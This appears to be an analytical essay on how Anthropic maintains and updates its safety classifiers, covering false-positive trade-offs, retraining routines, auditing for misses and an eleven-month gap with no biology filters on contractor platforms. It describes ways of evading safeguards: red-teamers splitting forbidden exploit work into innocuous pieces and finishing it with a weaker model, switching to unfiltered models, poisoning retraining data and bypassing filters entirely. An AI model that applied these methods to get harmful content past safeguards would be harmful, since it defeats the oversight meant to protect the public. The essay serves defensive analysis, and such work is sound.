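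This reversed at least part of what Anthropic had done in July. Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon's researchers were working with source code. If they were, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block much the same behaviour that it permitted two months later. The model had become better at hacking in the meantime, but Anthropic had changed its view of whether attackers or defenders benefit from the work.

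According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because of this policy change. Axios describes the same improvement as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users, which would include justified interventions.

Anthropic also says it widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. A wider margin normally means more false positives, but the company also moved the line from which it measures the margin. Once the filter allows people to find flaws in source code, it can be stricter around exploits and still stop fewer people overall.

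This time Anthropic tested whether the filter missed harmful requests and whether it blocked legitimate ones. The filter flagged nearly every prohibited or high-risk request in Anthropic's test set. On real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, it blocked much less than Fable 5's filter had, though still more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. However, Anthropic drew its vulnerability-finding examples from traffic selected by its own monitoring probes, so those tests probably leave out attacks that the probes miss.

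Some evidence came from outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, found no universal jailbreak, and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the missing parts. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

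Trajectory Labs' result suggests that any filter can separate defence from attack only up to a point. A policy that lets people fix flaws and write tests for the fixes also lets them combine those pieces elsewhere. Blocking the pieces would bring back the false positives that Anthropic had just removed. The company expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the loss small, but it doesn't report testing this.

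### Complaints from defenders

Anthropic always listed incident response, the work of containing and repairing a break-in, as a harmless use. But the earlier filter evidently interrupted it, since the company names it among the defensive tasks on which the classifier now triggers less often. A delay does more harm in incident response than in most jobs because the attacker may still be inside the system. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

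The complaints continued after the September update. In November, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gave a developer's account of asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he was building. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from finishing. He could have applied for verified access, but he objected to waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open model, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

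The post doesn't name the Claude model, so it may not have been Fable 5.1. Anthropic lists fixing a known flaw as a harmless use, so blocking it was a mistake by the company's own standard. But the writer also wants to test whether published attack code would work against his own service. That is close to exploit development, which Anthropic intends to block for anyone it hasn't verified.

He argues that criminals simply use models without safeguards, so the filter hinders only honest people. This argument is convincing for tasks that open models can do, and his success with GLM 5.3 suggests that his task was one of them. It is much less convincing for the hardest tasks, where Fable 5.1 would give a criminal something that no open model offers. The filter can't easily distinguish the two kinds of task, because it scores what a request is about and not whether a weaker model could have answered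 it.

### What Anthropic published about each change

| Change | Effect on the filter | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, AI-development safeguard becomes visible | Probably wider | Possibly more, no figure | No figure |
| July, new cybersecurity classifier | Wider | More in coding and debugging, no figure | Under 1% for one technique |
| August, new biology classifier | Narrower | About 85% fewer fallbacks of all kinds | No figure |
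| September, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter | Narrower | 60% fewer | Practically none on Anthropic's own test |

In July, Anthropic published a figure for the attacks its filters stopped, but not for the extra harmless requests they stopped. In August, it published a figure for harmless requests but not for attacks. Both times, it published the figure that had improved. It published both figures only for the September change, so that is the only one for which outsiders can compare the two kinds of error.

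Widening was also faster than narrowing. The July classifier was ready within 18 days of the suspension, while the biology filter stayed broad for two months. A developer can widen a filter using examples of what it missed, and can tolerate blocking some harmless requests for a while. Narrowing one safely takes expert advice and more testing, because the developer has to show that the change won't let dangerous requests through. A company under pressure will therefore tend to block too much first and correct it later, even if it would like to avoid blocking either too much or too little.

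All the reductions are relative, and the starting points are unclear. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1's false positives with those of Fable 5 "at launch" in one document and with those "before" in another. For example, if the launch filter stopped 100 harmless cybersecurity requests a day and the July classifier raised that to 150, a 60% cut from the July level would leave 60, only 40% fewer than at launch.

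Outside researchers could measure some of this by sending the same harmless prompts before and after each update. They have to run the first test before the update, because once Anthropic replaces a classifier, nobody else can test the old one. For biology, the very high refusal rates suggest that Okonkwo and colleagues tested their medical questions before August 7. If so, their results could serve as the earlier measurement, and running the same questions again would show how much of the 85% reached people asking about rare diseases.

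## What does it take to keep the feedback loop working?

Anthropic changed the filters on Fable 5 and its successor four times in about three months. Any filter in use needs changes like these, because attackers find new ways to disguise their requests, companies rewrite their policies, and new assistant models replace old ones. The routine below combines ordinary software practice with steps that AI companies have described.

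### One update from start to finish

Take the earlier example of a forged-passport request hidden in a long role-play. Once a reviewer has found the exchange, the developer could handle it as follows:

1. Confirm the miss by running the exchange through the current filter again and noting each tier's score.
2. Label the exchange under the written policy, and have a second person check the label.
3. Generate variants that put the same role-play around other harmful requests, along with harmless role-plays.
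4. Retrain the classifier that failed, using the old examples as well as the new ones.
5. Test it on stored attacks, on attacks kept out of training and on harmless traffic.
6. Run it in shadow deployment beside the current filter.
7. Reset the thresholds.
8. Release it to a small share of users, and then to everyone.
9. Keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong.

Confirming the miss also shows what needs fixing. If the first tier gave the exchange a low score, that tier needs retraining. If neither tier has a score on record, the filter may not have been running, in which case retraining would not help.

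Shadow deployment lets reviewers concentrate on the exchanges where the old and new filters disagree. Suppose that in a million exchanges the old filter would stop 500 and the new one 520, with 410 in common. Reviewers then have to read only the 90 that the new filter would release and the 110 that it would newly stop. At three minutes each, those 200 exchanges take ten hours.

But the gap stays open during the shadow run. Anthropic ran its production cascade in shadow for a month, which is reasonable for a new design but too slow for a jailbreak that is already spreading. A filter that flags 0.05% of 10 million daily exchanges produces about 5,000 flags in a day, enough to measure the rate to within about 3%, though that rate may not hold at weekends or during exams.

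Retraining also changes the scale of a classifier's scores, so the old threshold may stop far more or far less traffic than before. To stop 0.05% of 10 million exchanges, the developer can sort the scores and put the threshold just below the 5,000th highest score. Using traffic that reviewers have found harmless is safer, because a wave of attacks during the shadow run would otherwise add many high scores and raise the threshold.

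Anthropic's production cascade has two thresholds, and changing the probe affects both. The probe contributes 55% of the final score, so if a retrained probe scores escalated exchanges one point higher on average, their final scores rise by an average of 0.55 points, even though the second-tier classifier hasn't changed.

To switch back to an old classifier safely, the developer has to have stored it with its thresholds and, for a probe, the version of the assistant it was trained on. Switching back also reopens the gap that the update closed. A temporary text pattern for the known attack can cover part of that gap.

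### Where the time and the staff go

Building and evaluating a new classifier takes only about 1% to 11% of the one to ten days Anthropic allows for a quick adjustment. The rest goes to confirming the problem, reviewing the results and releasing the change safely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) credits 15 of its 29 authors with infrastructure or monitoring, three with red-teaming, and three with leading or developing the probe. Two people are in both the infrastructure and probe groups. Author credits are only a rough guide to staffing because they don't measure working hours, but these suggest that running a filter on live traffic takes more people than inventing one.

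The work also requires specialists who don't build software. Anthropic asks outside experts in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health to look for weaknesses in its policies, and uses what they find to change its detection systems. It has described the kinds of people on its Safeguards team but hasn't said how many there are or how many hours an update takes, so outsiders can't calculate the loop's wage costs, though they can estimate its computing costs fairly well.

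### Maintenance without a new attack

Much of the work recurs even if nobody finds a new jailbreak:

| What changes | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| The assistant model | Retrain the probe, reset the thresholds and repeat the attack tests |
| Either classifier | Reset the thresholds and compare decisions with the previous version |
| The policy | Relabel the affected training and test examples, then retrain |
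| What users ask about | Measure the flag rate again and label a fresh sample |

A new assistant model always requires a new probe, and Shire and Kim found that even an update to the existing model can disrupt an old probe.

Retraining the probe takes fairly little work. The labels describe the text, so the developer can reuse them and run the stored exchanges through the new model to collect its activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that more examples didn't improve it. But the stored replies come from older models, so the developer also needs some replies from the new one.

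The number of probes can still grow quickly. Anthropic can run several classifiers at the same time, each for a different kind of harm. A company with five assistant models, each needing its own probe for four kinds of harm, would have 20 probes to maintain.

A policy change can make old labels wrong. When Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, exchanges that reviewers had correctly labelled as forbidden became permissible. If the company had retrained on them without relabelling, it would have taught the new classifier the old policy. It would also have needed to revise its collection of old attacks in the same way, or the new classifier would have failed tests for following the new policy.

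Traffic can drift even when the policy stays the same. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of biology questions and nothing else. If biology makes up 2% of traffic during the holidays and 4% during term, the flag rate doubles from 0.02% to 0.04%. The developer can see this drift in the flag rate, but when attackers switch to a disguise the filter doesn't recognize, the flag rate may stay the same or even fall.

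### Learning new attacks without forgetting old ones

A classifier trained only on the latest attacks may lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built an assistant for its customers. They first tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on harmful requests. It blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50% when the researchers disguised them with a template, 20% with code and 12% with an encoding.

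Their own filter is a small language model with 137 million parameters. It also measures how unusual each prompt is:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here f(x) is a numerical summary of the prompt, μ is the average summary of training prompts that share a label, and Σ describes how those summaries vary. If the summary were a single number, d would be the number of standard deviations between the prompt and the average. The system calculates the prompt's distance from the safe average and from the unsafe average, and keeps the smaller one. If that distance is above a threshold, the prompt counts as new and triggers an update.

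This rule flagged 95.5% of the disguised attacks as new, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, 10 million exchanges a day would produce about 350,000 false alarms, far too many for the system to retrain itself without review. The attacks weren't entirely unfamiliar, since the researchers had trained the model on about 17,000 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual prompts. They had also limited the ordinary training prompts to 100 characters, so the rule may partly have been detecting length.

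Yang and colleagues updated the filter with about 50 examples of each of ten attacks, fed in one at a time. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The filter reached its best result on a new attack after a median of two examples and a maximum of 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four.

They then checked what the updates had done to performance on the 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were harmful and 314 harmless:

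| Update method | Median share of new attacks caught | Median F1 on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Small set of additional weights | 100% | 0.852 |
| Retraining all weights | 100% | 0.800 |

The researchers conclude that the lighter method forgets less. That may be right, but the second row could reflect a worse problem than forgetting, which is that full retraining taught the filter to block nearly everything. A filter that labeled all 954 prompts harmful would have an F1 of 0.803 by the usual formula and would catch 100% of new attacks. Every update example was an attack, so nothing in the updates taught the filter to leave harmless prompts alone.

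The lighter method's F1 of 0.852 is higher than a filter that blocks everything would score, but it doesn't show how many harmless users the method would wrongly block. On these prompts, the same F1 could come from a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of about 2%, or from a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of about 30%. A developer would need to know the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately.

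The experiment provides even less evidence about whether the filter still catches earlier attacks after later updates. In the main test, the researchers started from the same original filter for each attack. In a further test, they updated one filter on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test example. But they describe testing each attack after its own update, so the first attack's score predates the other nine updates. To show that the filter still caught the earlier attacks, they would have to rerun all ten tests after the last update.

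Mixing old attacks and harmless prompts into every update is a simple precaution against both problems. The weekly retraining in *JailbreaksOverTime* gave more encouraging results, but the jailbreaks in that study changed slowly.

### Finding what the filter has missed

If reviewers read only flagged exchanges, the feedback loop can appear to be working even though the filter misses as many harmful exchanges as before. Suppose 100 harmful exchanges arrive each day, and the filter catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 400 harmless ones. Reviewers correct the 400 mistakes, the developer retrains the filter, and the number of false flags falls to 200. The share of flags that are correct rises from 13% to 23%. The filter still misses 40 harmful exchanges a day, but reviewers never see them, so they are not counted in these figures or added to the training data.

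Active learning rarely picks out exchanges that score near zero, so the direct way to find such misses is to read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So if reviewers read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. That sounds reassuring, but at 10 million exchanges a day it still allows 10,000 misses a day:

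| Exchanges read, none harmful | Upper bound | Possible misses per day | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 15,000 hours |

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful exchange they read. A language model can review the larger samples, but if the same disguises get past both the filter and the model, a sample will appear clean even though it contains harmful exchanges.

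In the earlier example of a cascade, seven harmful exchanges per million got through, which would be 70 a day at ten million exchanges a day. A random sample of 3,000 exchanges would have about a 2% chance of including one. Random audits can therefore help rule out a large failure, but they rarely find new training examples.

Targeted sampling is better for that. Suppose half of the 70 misses come from a group of accounts that produces only 1% of traffic. Reading 3,000 exchanges from that group gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one miss. Anthropic looks for such groups by comparing accounts' behavior with typical use, watching for sudden spikes in activity, and following social media and hacker forums. It also sorts conversations into broad topics, which can reveal a subject that the filter's policy doesn't cover.

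Anthropic's September report on misuse describes one such search, which covered 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. Reviewers found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", according to the passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). Some could also have served military purposes. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* calls all 35 potentially concerning, which goes further than that passage. Most of what the reviewers found was harmless, even though the group was chosen for its high risk.

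In a cascade, the developer can also audit the first tier by running the second tier on a random 1% of the exchanges that the first tier cleared. In Anthropic's production system, which escalates 5.5% of traffic, this would add about 17% to the second tier's workload. The audit would expose attacks that only the first tier misses, but not those that both tiers miss.

None of these targeted searches can replace the random sample. A clean result for one group of accounts is not evidence about the other 99% of traffic, and attackers may be in a group that nobody thought to examine.

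### Keeping corrupted examples out

*Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can feed corrupted examples into this kind of loop and make the retrained filter less reliable. A developer that trains its filter on the public's messages therefore has to treat new training data with some suspicion.

Vetting an example starts with checking where it came from. An attack written by the company's own red-teamers deserves more trust than one from a new, anonymous account. The source also matters for examples labelled harmless, since someone could appeal against a correct block to get the exchange relabelled. Reviewers should check each example before a language model generates variants of it, because one bad original can otherwise become 1,000 bad variants.

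Limiting the weight of any one source reduces the damage when vetting fails. One way is OpenAI's square-root weighting, which kept heavy users from dominating its moderation data. The limit works only if the developer counts variants generated from an example towards that example's source and treats linked accounts as one source. But a strict limit also slows learning from honest reports, because the first report of a serious jailbreak may come from a single person.

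Tests before release need examples that have never passed through the loop, or the test data may contain the same corruption. They also need separate results for each subject. Suppose a filter's false-positive rate on a subject that makes up 0.1% of traffic rises from almost zero to 2%. The filter now blocks one in 50 harmless requests about that subject, but its overall false-positive rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.052%, a change that is easy to miss.

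A test can still miss a flaw that appears only in text nobody thought to include. If the developer has recorded the source of every example, it can later remove everything from a bad source and retrain the filter. Without that record, it would have to go back to an old version and lose all the good examples added since.

### Eleven months without biology filters

A company can do all this well and still leave some conversations unprotected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that its biology classifiers had not been protecting the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and many of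 the outside vendors that hired them screened them too loosely to stop even a less capable attacker.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Anthropic could investigate later only because it still had the raw transcripts. A company that deleted conversations after 30 days would have lost nearly all the evidence.

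Claude Sonnet 5 searched those transcripts, and staff read 92 that it flagged. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 screened the transcripts. The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone checking a random sample of those it passed as harmless, which would reveal harmful ones it had missed. Sonnet 5 also screened only what people wrote, not Claude's replies, so it may have missed requests that seemed harmless until Claude replied.

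Anthropic now says that its models posed a low risk in February, rather than the very low risk it reported at the time. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. The company also now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about.

No outside reviewer appears to have checked this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review but had not done so when the report came out.

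In a second failure involving the same group of workers, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers in place to block requests. Anthropic's own monitoring did not find the problem. The company learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

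Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, there's a good chance they avoided them altogether instead of finding a jailbreak.

The share of harmful traffic that a company catches is the filter's recall multiplied by the share of harmful traffic the filter reads, so a better classifier doesn't help with traffic that bypasses it. If recall is 95% and half of the harmful traffic goes through an unprotected route, the company catches 47.5% of the total. Raising recall to 99% increases that to only 49.5%. The filter read none of the traffic on the contractor platforms, so its quality made no difference there. An audit of ordinary customer traffic wouldn't have found this gap.

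Counting the flags might have revealed the problem. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. If the filter had flagged 0.05% of them, as Anthropic's cascade did on customer traffic, there would have been about 200 flags a day. The biology classifiers alone might have flagged far fewer, but weeks without a single flag should have prompted someone to check. A developer can also send a known harmful test prompt through every route each day and confirm that the filter blocks it and records the flag.

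Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. Such controls work only on routes that someone has thought to list. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a risk in its February report.
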